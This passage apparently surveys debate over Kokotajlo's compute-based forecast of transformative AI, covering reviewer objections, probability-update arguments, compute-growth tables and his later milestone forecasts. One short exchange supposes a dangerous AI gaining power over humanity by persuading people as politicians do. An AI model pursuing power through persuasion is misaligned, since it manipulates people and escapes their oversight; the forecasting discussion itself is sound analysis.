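Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret, three safety researchers who reviewed the essay for the Alignment Forum, found the five scenarios worrying and agreed that the scenarios should shift probability towards lower amounts of compute. They mainly doubted whether this should affect anyone's view of the next ten years. If the most convincing routes to transformative AI need a trillion times more compute, a reader might even conclude that transformative AI is a long way off. One reviewer compared it to learning that something can be done for 10^12 dollars, which gives no obvious reason to think it can be done for 10^6.

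Kokotajlo answered with an analogy in which you have no idea how much steel a planned bridge near your town will need, and think it could be anywhere from 10^2 to 10^9 tons. You then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. You rule out the highest amounts and spread their probability over the rest, so 10^3 tons becomes more likely too, even though you have learned nothing about small bridges.

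Another participant used two coins to show that this does not always work. You score 1 if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, you score 2 when the second coin is heads and 3 when it is tails. The chances of scoring 1, 2 and 3 are 50%, 25% and 25%. Seeing that the second coin is heads rules out a score of 3. Spreading the lost probability in proportion would give a two-thirds chance of scoring 1. The true chance is still one half, because the coins are independent, and all the lost probability goes to a score of 2. Similarly, AI that arrives after only a few more OOMs might depend on a lucky combination of methods that we can learn nothing about from the five projects.

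The mathematics is right, and it applies directly to Kokotajlo's calculation of the median, which spread 30 points of probability proportionally. If none of those points goes below the old 30% mark, the new median is at about the old 38% mark, or around 2045 by interpolation between Cotra's dates. A reader who moves from 50% to 80% still gets an earlier date, but the shift is perhaps half as large as in Kokotajlo's calculation.

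Kokotajlo's second argument did not depend on how people update. Someone with 80% below 12 OOMs and only 20% below six must put 60% on the range between them. Their probability would then have to rise steeply through that range and drop suddenly after it, and he saw no reason to be so much more confident in 11 OOMs than in 13. He argued that the case for 12 OOMs applies almost as well to 11, and the case for 11 almost as well to 10. He thought that anyone at 80% for 12 OOMs should have at least 50% at nine and 25% at six, and he gave the first six OOMs about as much probability as the next six. The other participant agreed that probability at low amounts should rise, by an amount between nothing and a proportional share.

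### Data, experiments and long tasks

Kokotajlo's hypothetical gives everybody more compute, memory and bandwidth, but no extra data. GPT-7 would need 10^17 tokens, about 30,000 times the 3.2 trillion tokens of public text that nostalgebraist later estimated. Video and audio would have to supply nearly all of the difference. Kokotajlo preferred to treat a data shortage as a delay of a couple of years rather than a reason to lower his answer. That seems too optimistic for GPT-7, though it is reasonable for Crystal Nights and Neuromorph, which would generate their own experience.

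An engineer in the aerospace industry made a related point about Skunkworks. A lack of good experiments often limited his work, for instance on how propellant sloshes in zero gravity, and more compute does not help a simulation whose physics is wrong. Kokotajlo basically agreed, but thought more compute would improve simulations that are already useful.

In another exchange, a commenter asked whether OmegaStar could outmanoeuvre humanity. A StarCraft game takes thousands of actions, he argued, while winning a war takes billions, with far richer information at every step. He thought each difference would add a few orders of magnitude to the compute required, bringing the total close to Cotra's higher estimates. Kokotajlo replied that practice on thousands of shorter games would probably carry over to longer ones, and that a dangerous system would not need to control robots. It could gain power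 by persuading people, as politicians and generals do. His answer reduces the number of steps the system has to plan, but it relies on the transfer between tasks that the commenter doubted.

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, thought Kokotajlo had left out the best use of the compute, searching for better learning algorithms. He saw only about a 15% chance that current deep learning was close to the best possible. If he was right, 12 OOMs would improve the methods as well as the models. This strengthens the case for a high answer, but it also makes the meaning of "2020's ideas" less clear, since a big enough search would quickly replace them.

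### Turning orders of magnitude into years

The essay gives a probability distribution over amounts of compute, so a forecaster also needs to know how fast compute will grow. Abram Demski, another safety researcher, raised this with Kokotajlo. On OpenAI's fast trend, in which compute doubled every 3.4 months, 12 OOMs would take about 11 years. On the older trend, which Demski read as one OOM every six or seven years, they would take about 75. He did not see how a conclusion about 2030 could hold regardless of which trend was used.

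Kokotajlo replied that the fast trend had always been unsustainable, and that neither he nor Cotra had relied on it. They had instead added up the effects of cheaper chips, growing budgets and better algorithms. He was quite confident that if six orders of magnitude more compute were enough with 2020's ideas, transformative AI would arrive by 2030, and he thought eight orders of magnitude would probably be available by then too.

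The record so far supports him on speed. The table below counts OOMs above GPT-3's 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. The algorithms column applies the threefold yearly gain that Epoch AI measured. The last row assumes training compute kept growing fourfold a year after Grok-3, because companies disclose too little for a direct count.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | OOMs from compute | OOMs from algorithms | Total |
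|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Grok-3, February 2025 | over 10^26 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| Largest run by the end of 2026 (extrapolated) | about 10^27 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 6.7 |

Demski's slower trend would have produced about one order of magnitude by now. At the present pace, the total will pass eight orders of magnitude in 2028 and reach 10^35 FLOP in about 2031.

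If the table is roughly right, the world has already gone through the first six OOMs, to which Kokotajlo gave something like 40% of his probability. AI systems in late 2026 prove theorems and write large programs, but they have not yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. That is weak evidence against the lowest part of his distribution. Epoch AI's figure for algorithms measures how much less compute is needed to reach abilities that models already had, and nobody can measure the reduction for an ability that no model has yet. Companies also need time to turn a trained model into changes in the economy. And compute used for reinforcement learning or for reasoning at run time does not fit into a single count. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, called the idea that one number for training compute determines ability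 "increasingly fraught".

### Kokotajlo's later forecasts

Kokotajlo became a professional forecaster. Later in 2021 he wrote a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged a garbled but basically reasonable history four years later. OpenAI hired him, he left in 2024 after a public dispute, and he founded the AI Futures Project. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but it was not their median. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing.

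His later forecasts concern narrower milestones than transformative AI. An automated coder is an AI that the leading company would keep even if it had to fire all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is one that the company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated coder | median late 2029 |
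| April 2026 | Automated coder | median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | median November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely during 2027 |

The first of these changes appeared in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. By then he had a new way to check his forecasts, by comparing actual progress with his own scenario. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the quantities they had forecast were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

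Kokotajlo's method still resembles the one he used in 2021, because his model contains an amount of effective compute at which the milestone arrives. But he no longer sets that amount by imagining what people could build with it. One replacement is based on how fast software engineers at AI companies work with AI help. In August, his median estimates were that they worked twice as fast as without it, that the excess over normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to working 20 times as fast. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* combined a fuller version of this with two other indicators, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete and the revenue of AI companies. All three gave similar dates, which he found encouraging. His final range ran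 from January 2027 (10%) to April 2030 (90%). Eli Lifland's estimates gave a median of January 2030 in the same model, so the choice of inputs still moves the date by years.

Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. All the forecasters in the group now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Their biggest single reason is METR's estimate for Anthropic.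 They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted these would change the main conclusion.
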